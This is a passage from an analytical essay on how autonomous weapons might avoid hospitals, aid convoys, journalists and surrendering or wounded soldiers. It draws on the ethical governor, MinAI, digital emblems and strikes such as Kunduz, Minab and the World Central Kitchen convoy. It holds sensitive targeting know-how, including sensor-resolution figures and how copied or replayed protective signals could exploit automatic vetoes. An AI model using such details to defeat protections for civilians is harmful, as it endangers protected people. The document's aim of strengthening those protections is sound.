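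The Joint Chiefs of Staff combine errors in the same way but apply no multiple. Their figures are already cautious, because each is a radius that contains 90% of errors. If the 10 and 15 metre figures were such radii, their method would give a margin of about 78 metres. Around a hospital of 80 by 50 metres, a 114-metre margin bars the weapon from about 7.5 hectares, including the building, and a 78-metre margin bars it from about 4.3 hectares. In a dense town, a few dozen of the larger zones could cover most of the search area, so a commander who is short of targets has a reason to prefer a smaller multiple.

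In the American method, analysts usually measure outward from the target and check for protected objects within the radius. For moving targets, they may instead measure outward from protected objects along the expected route, which produces the same shape as an exclusion zone. But when a protected object is inside the radius, the analyst studies the strike more closely, perhaps with another fuse or aim point, whereas an autonomous weapon with a categorical exclusion holds fire.

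Jamming can make a fixed margin far too small. If the weapon loses satellite navigation and its error grows from 15 metres to 150, the same rule requires a margin of about 511 metres. The software should recalculate the margin from the weapon's current navigation error, and hold fire if it cannot estimate that error reliably. No multiple of the navigation error protects against a mistake such as plotting the hospital in the wrong street.

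### The software veto

Because exclusions come before every other check, the weapon's software needs a veto that overrides any target match. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed the best-known design of this kind in research for the US Army. He called it an ethical governor, after the device that James Watt used to regulate the speed of steam engines. It stands between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon itself. Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan described a prototype in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009). It works in four steps:

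1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into statements, such as "the target is inside a cemetery".
2. It tests the proposed attack against every prohibition. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. It looks for an obligation to attack this target, derived from the mission orders and rules of engagement. Without one, it also blocks the attack.
4. It searches the available weapons, aim points and release positions for a combination with acceptable civilian harm, given the target's military importance. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

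The veto is the second step, and the case for attacking is considered only in the third. Arkin also designed a "responsibility advisor" to explain a refusal to the operator and handle any decision to override it.

The team tested the prototype in MissionLab, a robot mission simulator. In one scenario, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack. An American drone had found a similar gathering in Afghanistan in 2006, and US forces held fire. In another scenario, the drone found an enemy convoy near civilian buildings, and the governor permitted an attack after choosing a weapon and release position that reduced the expected damage.

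These runs showed that the logic worked when the facts were right. They did not test whether a real drone could obtain those facts, because the simulator supplied the cemetery's location and the fighters' identity. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist and critic of autonomous weapons, has argued that machines lack the sensing and understanding to tell civilians from combatants. If he is right, a governor has nothing reliable to apply its rules to. His objection is weaker for buildings, because people can supply their locations in advance, but the governor then depends on the quality of that list.

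A missing entry is especially dangerous because the software does not treat it as a source of doubt. Under the four questions set out earlier, the weapon refers a case when it is unclear whether a place is excluded. If nobody has listed a hospital, the software returns a definite no, because the map looks the same whether a town has no hospitals or nobody has looked for any. Programmers could reduce the problem by storing the date analysts last surveyed each part of the map and treating any part with an old date or no date as unclear.

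Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott proposed a narrower veto, "MinAI", in *The Humanitarian Imperative for Minimally-Just AI in Weapons* (2021), contrasting it with Arkin's approach, which they called maximally just. People would choose the target as they do now, and the weapon would gain only the ability to call off the attack if it detected something plainly protected, such as a marked hospital or a person surrendering. It would not judge proportionality.

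MinAI is attractive because its failures should do little harm. If it fails to recognise a hospital, the weapon does what it would have done without MinAI. This holds only if commanders are as careful as before, and some may skip a check because they expect the weapon to catch mistakes. Scholz and Galliott recognised that an enemy can also paint a protective emblem on an ammunition store. In a weapon that selects its own targets, MinAI could be a second safeguard behind the mapped zones, but if it failed, no human would have chosen the target beforehand.

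In *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021) proposed a shared network on which hospitals, aid organisations and armed forces could report protected sites in a standard digital format. A distributed ledger would keep a record that no party could alter undetected, and software would combine reports from several sources to judge their reliability. The proposal is a concept for later trials. It also depends on good faith, because anyone who wanted to bomb hospitals could use the network to locate them. Devitt and colleagues cite evidence that Russian and Syrian forces deliberately attacked medical facilities.

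### How listed sites still come under fire

Five kinds of failure can defeat a veto that works exactly as designed.

| Failure | Result in flight | A check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing entry | The weapon has no zone for the site | Comparison with recent images, public maps and aid organisations' own lists |
| Stale entry | The zone surrounds an address that the hospital has left | An expiry date, after which someone must confirm the entry |
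| Wrong coordinates | The zone, or the intended target, is in the wrong place | A second location from an independent source |
| List not loaded | The software finds no zones anywhere | A lock that prevents release without a current list |
| Site changed in use | The zone protects a site that has become military, or a target record covers one that has become civilian | Fresh intelligence and a person's decision |

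On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list. A US Central Command investigation found that the crew had taken off early for what it believed was an emergency, without the usual briefing or the list. A communications failure in flight then cut off electronic messages.

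The crew was looking for a government building that the Taliban had seized. After the crew moved away to avoid a suspected missile, its targeting system pointed to an open field more than 300 metres from that building. The crew chose the nearest large building that roughly fitted the description, which was the hospital. About a minute before firing, it sent the hospital's coordinates to its headquarters. Staff there had access to the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates were on it.

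Kunduz is strong evidence for a software veto at headquarters, because a computer could have compared the two sets of coordinates almost instantly. The crew had no no-strike list, so a veto on board would have helped only if it blocked firing whenever the list was missing. The strike was also typical in that it took place in an emergency. Devitt and colleagues report that most attacks on hospitals by the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen occurred during dynamic targeting, in which forces strike targets that appear at short notice, even though those hospitals were also on no-strike lists. An autonomous weapon always chooses its targets at short notice, so its check has to work under the conditions in which human checks have most often failed.

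A veto would not have helped in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, when American bombs struck the Chinese embassy and killed three people during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. The CIA had meant to nominate the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress in July 1999 that officers had only a street address and had estimated the location with a method unsuited to the purpose. The location they identified was the embassy's, a few hundred metres from the real target. The databases that should have flagged the error still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996, and no reviewer caught either mistake.

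Software comparing the target with the list would have found no conflict and cleared the strike. Different offices made the two errors, and each error kept the other from being noticed. Some American officials knew where the new embassy was, but the people reviewing the target did not consult them. China rejected the explanation that the bombing was a mistake.

A no-strike list is also of little use when forces think a site's function has changed. In August 2025, Israeli troops fired on Nasser Hospital in Gaza and killed at least 20 people, five of them journalists. The soldiers knew the building was a hospital. After an initial inquiry, the military said they had aimed at a camera they believed Hamas was using to watch them. Reuters later reported that the camera was its own. A no-strike zone programmed into an autonomous weapon would at least have prevented it from attacking by itself on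 such grounds.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. According to The New York Times (2026), the school was on the same block as buildings used by the Revolutionary Guards' navy, and its site had once been part of their base. By June, the United States had acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Guards base. In October, DeCamp (2026) reported in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* that the US government had still not admitted responsibility.

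The military's records still classified the school as part of an Iranian naval facility. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, MIDB. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the record. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

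American procedure already had a rule for such places. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require analysts to give a protected site on a military installation its own outline and record, and to assume that it has a civilian function unless they can confirm otherwise. They also say images used to estimate collateral damage should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver. The images used for Minab were seven years old, according to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder. But the Joint Chiefs specify that this limit does not set how often the databases themselves must be updated, so a target record can grow old without breaching it.

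People also had chances to catch the error. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report, based on three sources, that senior officials bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old target data. American doctrine includes a check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, but commanders may skip it, and it is unclear whether anyone carried it out before this strike. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

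AI's role is not settled. The Decoder cites earlier reports that the Maven Smart System, which has Anthropic's Claude model built in, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but that figure does not establish that the school was one of them. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributed the mistake to people and said the compound was probably already on Central Command's target list. The legal scholar Crootof (2026) likewise places Minab in a series with Kunduz in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*.

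Later reporting gives AI a larger role. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, describes a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review named flawed intelligence, outdated images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing factors. The headline goes further than the officials did, since they named AI as one of four factors and the Pentagon had published no conclusion blaming it. In October, Pentagon leaders planned to withhold the review until after the November midterm elections.

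The analyst questioned the classification in 2019, so the AI tools of 2026 did not create the error, though they may have helped it go uncorrected. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that such systems can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgement. A staff that receives hundreds of suggested targets in a day has less time to check how old each record is.

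The missiles were Tomahawks, according to Erfan, and crews give a Tomahawk its target in advance. An autonomous weapon with the same data would have done no better, because the records listed the school as a military building and the weapon would have had no protected zone around the school. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare target records with public sources such as Google Maps and pass any conflict to a person. The software would only have to detect that a public map showed a school where the military's record showed a naval facility, not decide whether the building was a lawful target.

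## Recognising medical staff, aid workers and journalists

Ambulances, medics on foot and reporters move, so an autonomous weapon cannot rely on a list of coordinates to avoid them, as it can with a hospital. It has to recognise them. Treaties give some of them an emblem for this purpose, but many protected people have no emblem or do not display theirs.

### What the emblems do in law

The Geneva Conventions recognise the red cross and the red crescent, and a 2005 protocol added the red crystal, a red square frame standing on one corner. Military medical services, authorised civilian hospitals and the Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations may use these emblems. D'Cunha and Vignati (2026), in *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem*, compare them to a lighthouse because they make visible a protection that the law already gives. An army surgeon has this protection with or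 without an armband, and a rifleman does not gain it by putting one on.

ICRC advisers D'Cunha and Vignati point out that those in charge of a medical unit may decide when, where and how to display the emblem. An army can therefore cover the crosses on its ambulances to hide the vehicles from enemy aircraft, and they remain protected.

Journalists have no treaty emblem. Additional Protocol I provides for an identity card, but no airborne camera could read it. The word "PRESS" on a vest or car is a professional custom. Aid organisations outside the Red Cross and Red Crescent generally use their own logos, which no treaty defines.

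### Why many protected people go unmarked

People also leave off their markings because they fear the markings will draw fire. According to Bellingcat's *Shot From Above* (2025), a journalist in Gaza who was hit just after filming with a drone was not wearing his press vest because he felt it put him at greater risk. Many Ukrainian army medics have removed or covered their crosses near the front for the same reason.

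Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms unit, told Swissinfo for *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* (2026) that some people may have worried in 1864, when the emblem was adopted, that marked ambulances would attract more attacks, but that "the opposite proved true". He gave no figures, and the effect of marking probably depends on the attacker. Marking helps prevent mistaken attacks on ambulances, but it also makes medics easier to find for an attacker who wants to kill them.

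On 12 July 2007, two American Apache helicopters fired on a group of about ten men in the New Baghdad district of Baghdad. Two of the men, Namir Noor-Eldeen and Saeed Chmagh, worked for Reuters. They carried press cards but, according to a US officer, wore nothing that identified them as journalists. Some of the other men appear to have had weapons, and the gunner already had permission to fire at what he described as five or six men with assault rifles. Noor-Eldeen then looked round a corner to photograph American vehicles about 100 metres away, and the gunner mistook his long lens for a rocket-propelled grenade launcher.

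After the first attack, a van stopped to pick up the wounded Chmagh. The helicopters fired again, killing Chmagh and the driver and badly wounding two children in the van whom the crews had not seen. The military reportedly defended this second attack by saying that the van had no markings to suggest it was an ambulance. This defence misunderstands what the emblem means. The van was unmarked because its driver was a passer-by who had stopped to help.

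Press vests might not have saved the two men in the first attack, because lettering is hard to read from a helicopter and the crew was looking for weapons.

### From emblem to pixels

Software can recognise an emblem only if the camera captures it in enough detail. As an illustration, suppose a drone is 5 kilometres from an ambulance with a one-metre red cross on its roof. The drone's camera is zoomed in to a 2-degree field of view and produces an image 1,920 pixels wide.

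```
width of the scene = 2 × 5,000 m × tan(1°)  ≈ 175 m
one pixel          = 175 m ÷ 1,920          ≈ 9 cm
one-metre emblem                            ≈ 11 pixels across
```

Each arm is about a third as wide as the whole cross, or just under four pixels. If the drone sees the roof from 30 degrees above the horizontal, the cross appears half as tall, and one of its arms narrows to about two pixels. With a 20-degree field of view, which is much better for searching a large area, the whole cross fits into about one pixel. A medic's armband or the lettering on a press vest, perhaps 10 centimetres high, takes up about one pixel even at full zoom.

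Mud, smoke, dust and camouflage netting can hide an emblem of any size. A cross on the side of a vehicle is invisible from directly above. Some medical units work in tents or borrowed buildings, with whatever markings they can improvise.

Thermal cameras, which many armed forces use at night, record the heat that surfaces give off, so red and white paint at the same temperature look almost the same in their images. Devitt and colleagues warn that a coloured marking may therefore not help a pilot using an infrared sensor. They also cite an analysis of mistaken attacks on hospitals in Afghanistan and Yemen, in which the attackers recognised neither the buildings' medical use nor the symbols on them.

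### What the detection experiments measured

Devitt and colleagues also showed that standard software can find a red cross in video. They used Faster R-CNN, a neural network that proposes regions of an image that may contain an object, then labels each region and adjusts the box around it. In footage of a mobile military hospital, it drew boxes around tents and trucks and separate ones around the crosses on them. A simple rule could then treat any cross inside a tent's box as being on that tent.

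The demonstration consists of labelled example images, which show only that the network can recognise emblems under some conditions. It does not report how many emblems the network missed or how often it detected one that was not there. It also does not test how distance, angle, dirt or darkness affect performance, or whether the network would mistake a red-and-white advertisement for an emblem.

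Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* that cars already recognise road signs in real time. Protective emblems can be harder to recognise because, unlike road signs, they may be seen from any angle or height, damaged by shelling or covered with netting.

Published error rates for detecting protective emblems from the air were still hard to find in 2026, but a study of weed detection gives some idea of how unreliable a similar detector can be. *Towards Robust Deep Learning-based Rumex Obtusifolius Detection from Drone Images* (2026) compares neural networks that detect broad-leaved dock, which grows in meadows and pastures, in images from 14 drone flights. It reports their precision, the share of detections that are correct, and their recall, the share of real cases they find.

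The strongest network had a median precision of 0.82 and a median recall of 0.87. Its results on four flights labelled with the same place name, Herrenpuent, were far less consistent:

| Flight | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 13 | 0.21 | 1.00 |

On flight 5, the network missed more than half of the real cases, and 94% of its detections were wrong. These figures show that a good median can hide very poor results on particular flights. They do not predict how well an emblem detector would perform, because a red cross on a white background should be easier to find than a green plant in a green field. An emblem detector with low recall would leave ambulances exposed, and one with low precision would stop so many lawful strikes that a commander might be tempted to switch it off.

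### The World Central Kitchen convoy

On 1 April 2024, Israeli drones struck three cars belonging to World Central Kitchen, an American food charity, and killed seven aid workers in Gaza. The charity had put its logo on the car roofs and had given the Israeli authorities its plans in advance. One of the dead was Australian, and the Australian government appointed the retired air chief marshal Mark Binskin to examine Israel's response. Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) published his findings in *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024).

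An internal Israeli inquiry found that the drone operators could not see the roof stickers at night. Binskin, who watched the unedited 90-minute video, raised no objection and criticised Israel for leaving this out of its public statement. Bellingcat's *Strike That Killed World Central Kitchen Workers Bears Hallmarks of Israeli Precision Strike* (2024) had noted that a photograph clearly showed the logo on at least one roof, and judged that it was probably visible from above, depending on the camera. World Central Kitchen still maintains that the Israeli military had "full visual clarity" on its marked vehicles.

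The Israeli finding is more plausible on this narrow point, because the strikes took place between 23:09 and 23:13 and a printed sticker obvious in a daytime photograph can disappear in a thermal image. Israel weakened its case by first showing foreign officials a grainy clip of about five minutes.

The charity's account of notification is better supported. It had sent the Israeli liaison office a list of the vehicles, the names and photographs of the people, and a detailed route. The office approved the plan and passed it to the army's Southern Command, which distributed the convoy's movements in a separate annex some hours after the main order. The details never reached the brigade or the drone operator, so the people deciding whether to fire did not have them.

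The brigade knew it was watching an aid convoy. A locally hired guard on one of the trucks fired into the air, and the brigade's staff concluded that Hamas was hijacking the aid. They asked to strike the escort vehicles outside the warehouse, but higher command refused because the aid trucks were too close. A drone operator then mistakenly reported that someone had put a gun into one of the charity's cars. When the cars drove away from the trucks, the brigade's staff decided that the cars could now be targeted.

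Meanwhile, the liaison office was trying to ask the charity about the armed men. It contacted the charity's US headquarters, which eventually reached a worker at the warehouse on WhatsApp. These messages appear to have continued after the first missile struck.

A legible logo would probably not have stopped the attack. In September 2026, a Guardian investigation, republished in the Irish Examiner as *'Guilt by association'*, quoted Nochi Mendel, the reserve colonel who ordered the strikes, as saying that the aid workers had "mixed together" with supposed Hamas men and that he would do the same again. Another officer familiar with the case estimated that 99% of qualified people would have fired the first missile under the army's usual procedures. A logo shows which organisation a car belongs to, but Mendel had decided that contact with armed men made the whole convoy a target.

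In August 2026, Israel closed its investigation into the killing of seven World Central Kitchen workers without criminal charges, as Chatelle reported in *Israel slammed for closing probe into killing of seven World Central Kitchen workers* (2026). Britain, Australia and Canada called the decision "shameful", according to the Irish Examiner. Shehadi's *World Central Kitchen deaths* (2026) reports that Israel had described the strike as justified.

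The colonel's theory about the convoy would not have affected an autonomous weapon with a categorical exclusion for notified aid vehicles. But someone would have had to load the vehicles' details and route into the weapon that evening, and the weapon would have had to track them as they moved. If the annex did not reach the brigade in time, the weapon might also have lacked that information.

### Marks for other sensors

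After the strike, Israel considered marking aid vehicles with stickers visible to thermal cameras, according to SOFX's *Israel military action results in aid worker casualties*. Armies already mark their own vehicles with panels that reflect the cold sky. The panels look dark against the warmer metal around them, which helps friendly pilots recognise the vehicles. Additional Protocol I also allows for emblems that infrared devices can detect.

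The treaty also provides for light and radio signals. Its drafters introduced a flashing blue light in the 1970s for medical aircraft, because nobody could see the cross on the fuselage at night. Some medical ships and aircraft use such signals today. An autonomous weapon could recognise them by these signals only if it had a suitable receiver and software that could interpret them.

Hinck and colleagues propose an emblem that works across several frequencies. A hospital would transmit a radar signal, and an approaching weapon would use it to calculate the hospital's position. The weapon would look up this position in a database of protected sites, then send a radio query to an electronic tag at the hospital. If the tag answered correctly, the weapon would abort and steer away. If any step failed, a person could decide. Hinck and colleagues did not test this concept in the field.

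The time available for such an exchange depends on how far away the weapon can read the mark. Hinck and colleagues estimate that a weapon can read a predefined visual sign from roughly 100 metres, or farther with a long zoom lens, and the best electronic tags from up to 2 kilometres. A munition diving at 50 metres per second would cover those distances in 2 and 40 seconds, and a cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second would cover them in 0.4 and 8 seconds.

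Electronic marks also need protection against copying, because an enemy could record a hospital's signal and play it back from an ammunition depot. Hinck and colleagues suggest digital certificates like those that web browsers use to check websites. A trusted organisation would sign each certificate and could revoke it after misuse. However, a standard certificate may not fit on a simple tag without a battery, because the certificate takes up one to two kilobytes and the tag holds about one.

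They would have a central neutral body, such as the ICRC, issue and revoke certificates. The ICRC's own advisers want no central control over its digital emblem, so that each authority can decide when to display it. A central body could cancel a false emblem more quickly, but every warring party would have to trust it, and a weapon already in flight might not receive the cancellation.

The digital emblem is the best funded of these projects and the most advanced diplomatically, but it is designed to protect against attacks on computer networks. It is a cryptographic signature that shows attackers that a server belongs to a hospital or a humanitarian organisation. The ICRC presented a prototype, developed with the Swiss university ETH Zurich, on 9 July 2026. Its director-general said that day that no recognised digital emblem yet existed, as La Télé reported in *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation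 d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026). Swissinfo reports that the next phase of testing will take several years. States will also have to change the law, either by amending an annex to Additional Protocol I or by negotiating a new protocol.

The technical standard is also at an early stage. The IETF, an open organisation that writes internet standards, asked its working group to produce the requirements, an architecture and a protocol, in that strict order. The group planned its last call for comments on the requirements for November 2025 but was still revising them in July 2026. The requirements draft, *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), says attackers must be able to check an emblem without the hospital noticing. Otherwise, checking would warn the hospital of the attack, so attackers would avoid doing it. Hospitals must also be able to remove the emblem if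 they think it puts them at greater risk.

For now, each digital emblem has to identify what it protects by an internet domain name. A munition above an ambulance can detect the roof but has no domain name to look up. Fainchtein and colleagues mention chips attached to physical objects as a possible extension, but this is outside the group's current task.

| Mark | Attacks it could help prevent | Main weakness | State in 2026 |
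|---|---|---|---|
| Painted emblem or "PRESS" lettering | Those guided by eye or ordinary camera | Distance, dirt and darkness | In use |
| Thermal marking | Those guided by thermal camera | Weak contrast, and few vehicles carry it | Allowed by treaty for emblems; proposed for Gaza aid vehicles |
| Flashing blue light or radio signal | Those on medical aircraft and ships, if the attacker can receive the signal | It reveals the position | In use on some aircraft and ships |
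| Radar beacon or electronic tag | Those by weapons with a matching receiver | Jamming and copying | Concept |
| Digital emblem | Cyberattacks only | Physical weapons do not read it | Prototype |

### False marks

Additional Protocol I prohibits improper use of the emblems, and using one to kill, injure or capture an enemy by deceit is a serious violation. Misuse is often innocent, as when a pharmacy or a volunteer driver puts up a red cross without knowing that the law restricts its use. Both deliberate and innocent misuse give soldiers a reason to doubt genuine emblems.

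Israel reported a case of deliberate impersonation in August 2025. According to Particle.news' *IDF Strike Kills Five Armed Operatives Posing as World Central Kitchen Staff*, the Israeli military saw armed men in aid workers' vests with a vehicle that carried World Central Kitchen's logo. It asked the charity whether the vehicle and the people were its own, learned that they were not, and struck. The charity condemned the impersonation. If this account is accurate, the markings delayed the attack while the military checked, and it still hit its target. An autonomous weapon would have had to hold fire while a person made that check.

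False protective marks are more useful to an enemy when weapons respond to them automatically. Hinck and colleagues argue that a person can often notice a red cross on an unlikely building, whereas a signal that disables weapons works wherever someone places the transmitter. They add that the weapon's owner may never find out that the weapon avoided a target because of an emblem. Engineers can reduce this problem by having the weapon record each refusal to attack and report it when it next has a connection. Staff could then investigate suspicious cases, such as a column of tanks with crosses painted on the turrets.

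### What the software should conclude from a mark

An autonomous weapon should not strike if it detects a protective emblem, even though the emblem may be deceptive, and it should never treat a missing emblem as a reason to strike. This is because detecting an emblem is stronger evidence about whether a vehicle is protected than failing to detect one. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of the vehicles matching a truck profile are ambulances or aid vehicles, and that 70% of those carry a mark. If the detector finds 80% of the marks, it identifies 56% of the protected vehicles. Suppose it also reports a mark on 1% of the other vehicles, through error or deception.

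```
mark detected:     0.05 × 0.56 ÷ (0.05 × 0.56 + 0.95 × 0.01)  ≈ 75% protected
no mark detected:  0.05 × 0.44 ÷ (0.05 × 0.44 + 0.95 × 0.99)  ≈ 2.3% protected
```

When the detector finds a mark, the probability that the vehicle is protected rises from 5% to 75%. When it finds none, the probability falls only to 2.3%, so a weapon that attacked every truck without a detected mark would hit a protected vehicle about once in 44 strikes. If the detector finds only 10% of the marks at night, finding none barely lowers the probability, to 4.7%.

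Armies often build ambulances on the same chassis as their trucks, so an unmarked ambulance may match the target profile and receive a high confidence score as a truck of that model. The software should therefore estimate whether the camera could have seen an emblem. If the roof was out of view, or a cross would have covered only three pixels, the software should answer "unsure" when asked whether the vehicle belongs to an excluded category, and the weapon should refer the case to a person. Even if the camera has a clear view of a bare roof, the weapon needs positive evidence that the truck is a lawful target.

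Hinck and colleagues also consider the opposite approach for medics and other people on the move. Manufacturers would fit an electronic tag to every portable weapon, and an autonomous weapon would spare anyone without a tag. A broken or jammed tag would make the autonomous weapon hold fire, which is the safer error. But every army would have to tag its own rifles so that enemy weapons could find them, and any soldier could gain protection by removing the tag.

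## Recognising people who are wounded, surrendering or defenceless

A medic can wear a red cross, but a rifleman who collapses from a wound still wears the uniform that marked him as a lawful target a minute earlier. Software would have to recognise his change in status from his posture, his movements and what is happening around him.

Under Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a person who is captured, surrenders or is incapacitated is *hors de combat*, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape.

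### Capture

Prisoners keep that status even when no guard can see them. *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023) describes a platoon that has taken 60 prisoners and has no room for them in its trenches. The commander sends them with four guards to a building 500 metres away, then recalls the guards when fighting breaks out. Nobody may harm the prisoners, even though some might escape and rejoin their army.

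A drone camera would show 60 men in enemy uniform in a building with nobody guarding it. In other cases a camera might record bound hands or an armed escort, but here only the platoon knows that the men were captured earlier. The capturing army can protect them better than any software can, by sending the building's position to every weapon in the area as an excluded zone. It has to do so quickly, because a munition launched before the capture would have no such zone.

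### Surrender

Soldiers on land usually surrender by laying down their weapons and raising their hands, although no treaty prescribes the gesture. A soldier taken by surprise may raise his hands while still carrying a rifle. A tank crew turns the gun away and climbs out. Pilots have no universally accepted signal. Whatever the method, the soldier must make his intention clear and surrender unconditionally.

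A camera can record a dropped rifle, raised hands or an open hatch. The ICRC gives the example of one soldier laying down his weapon and another about to shoulder his. They are hard to tell apart partly because, for a moment, both are moving their arms with a rifle in their hands. A few seconds later, one rifle is on the ground and the other is pointing at somebody. Software that follows the whole movement is more likely to tell them apart than software that classifies a single image, but waiting lets an armed man shoot first. That risk is easier to accept for an unmanned weapon than for a soldier.

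States disagree about what a white flag means. According to the ICRC, Belgium, Cameroon, France and the Dominican Republic treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States take it as a request to talk. At Goose Green, during the 1982 Falklands War, a British lieutenant and two soldiers went forward to accept what they thought was a surrender, and enemy fire killed them. Jasutis and colleagues describe the incident as disputed, since one group of Argentines may have been trying to surrender while another, unaware of the flag, kept firing.

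An autonomous weapon can hold fire without resolving this disagreement, because on either reading people who show a white flag and stop shooting should not come under fire. The flag's intended meaning does matter to whoever walks over to collect them. The software would still have to work out which soldiers the flag covers, and an image of one flag above a long trench may not show this.

Context can also change the meaning of a movement after the surrender has begun. Jasutis and colleagues imagine 40 soldiers who lay down their weapons and walk towards the enemy's trenches. At 50 metres, half of them start to run. They may be attacking, or fleeing shells from their own side, and it matters whether anyone had told them to approach slowly. A camera that measures their speed cannot show what instructions they received.

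### Incapacity

A wounded soldier is protected from attack only if his wounds leave him unable to defend himself. If he keeps shooting, he remains a lawful target however badly he is hurt. An unconscious soldier is protected even if there is a loaded rifle beside him.

Sensors can detect that someone is lying still, has lost a limb or is bleeding heavily, but they are much less able to determine why he is still. He may be unconscious, asleep or waiting in ambush, and the law protects him only if he is unconscious. A sleeping soldier is a lawful target, although he could look the same in a thermal image as a soldier knocked out by a blast.

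Wounded people can also move in misleading ways. The ICRC notes that a soldier in unbearable pain may gesture incoherently, and that another may move towards the enemy's lines to surrender and get medical care. Software trained to recognise an assault could classify the second soldier as an attacker.

### How far the technical evidence goes

Hinck and colleagues propose training software to recognise wounded and surrendering people in drone footage. Developers would collect video from ordinary and thermal cameras, balance it between day and night, and label the people in it. The software would use pose estimation, which locates a person's joints in an image and infers posture from them, and would at least sort people into protected and unprotected. If it detected a protected person, it could abort the attack or prompt an operator to do so. Hinck and colleagues report no trained model or error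 rates.

The suggested data would come from online videos and military recordings, but someone labelling a clip of a motionless soldier usually cannot find out whether he was unconscious. If the labels are guesses, software that reproduces them perfectly will also reproduce the wrong ones. More footage would not solve this problem.

Distance also limits what software can recognise. The drone camera in the earlier emblem example recorded about 9 centimetres per pixel from 5 kilometres away. At that scale, a man 1.75 metres tall lying on open ground is about 19 pixels long, his forearm is about one pixel wide, and a 90-centimetre rifle is 10 pixels long and less than one wide. Software could probably find the man but would have little evidence of what he was holding. At 500 metres, with the same zoom, the rifle is about 100 pixels long, and posture should be clear. Even then, a camera directly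 above a standing man with raised hands shows mostly his head and palms, because his arms point towards the lens.

Detecting a weapon also does not show whether anyone is using it. *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015) suggests that a system might identify enemy troops by looking for a body-sized heat signature within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. A soldier who has just laid his rifle at his feet would still match this description.

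Remote casualty assessment addresses incapacity more directly. In the Triage Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, teams send drones and ground robots into staged disasters to find casualties and report signs such as severe bleeding, laboured breathing and whether a person responds to a voice. Actors and mannequins play the casualties. The robots can approach within a few metres, and nobody is shooting at them or pretending to be hurt to ambush them. The assessments are also meant to establish how urgently a person needs treatment, which is different from whether that person can still fight. A soldier with a shattered leg may need a tourniquet at once and still be able to throw a grenade, so even a perfect medical report would settle only part of the legal question.

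Some South Korean sentry guns already in the field reportedly give spoken warnings and recognise several signs of surrender (Wood, 2026, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*). A gun fixed beside a guarded border has an easier task than a munition over a battlefield, because the ground in front of it is familiar and anyone crossing it can be told what to do.

### Sparrow's argument and the replies

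Sparrow accepted that machines might learn to tell tanks from cars, but argued that they would still struggle to recognise surrender. An attacker must spare people who have surrendered, so a machine has to recognise what people are doing as well as what they are. The signals of surrender vary between countries and types of unit, so the machine must in effect identify an intention. Some soldiers feign surrender, so it must also tell real intentions from false ones. He concluded that machines would probably be unreliable at this for years, perhaps decades.

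How serious that is depends on the standard applied. Sparrow sets out three: soldiers' actual record in war, the performance of soldiers who make every reasonable effort, and near perfection. The choice depends on the earlier dispute about the purpose of the rules. Matching soldiers' actual record is enough if the rules exist only to reduce wrongful deaths, but not if a surrendering man has a right to his enemy's care.

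Wood replies that the law does not require an attacker to guess a soldier's intention. Article 41 protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" his intention, so he has to make himself understood. The recognised gestures also tend to disarm him, since he cannot fire a rifle with empty hands in the air. Machines can learn to recognise these gestures. The wording also supports Wood on feigned surrender, because a clear signal protects the person who gives it until he commits a hostile act or tries to escape. A machine could spare everyone who gives the signal and leave others to identify those who are feigning.

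Wood's reply deals less well with the variety of signals people use to surrender. A gesture can be clear to a person but missing from the software's training data. Article 41 also covers anyone whom the attacker *should* recognise as out of the fight, and a surrendering soldier cannot know which gestures an enemy programmer included.

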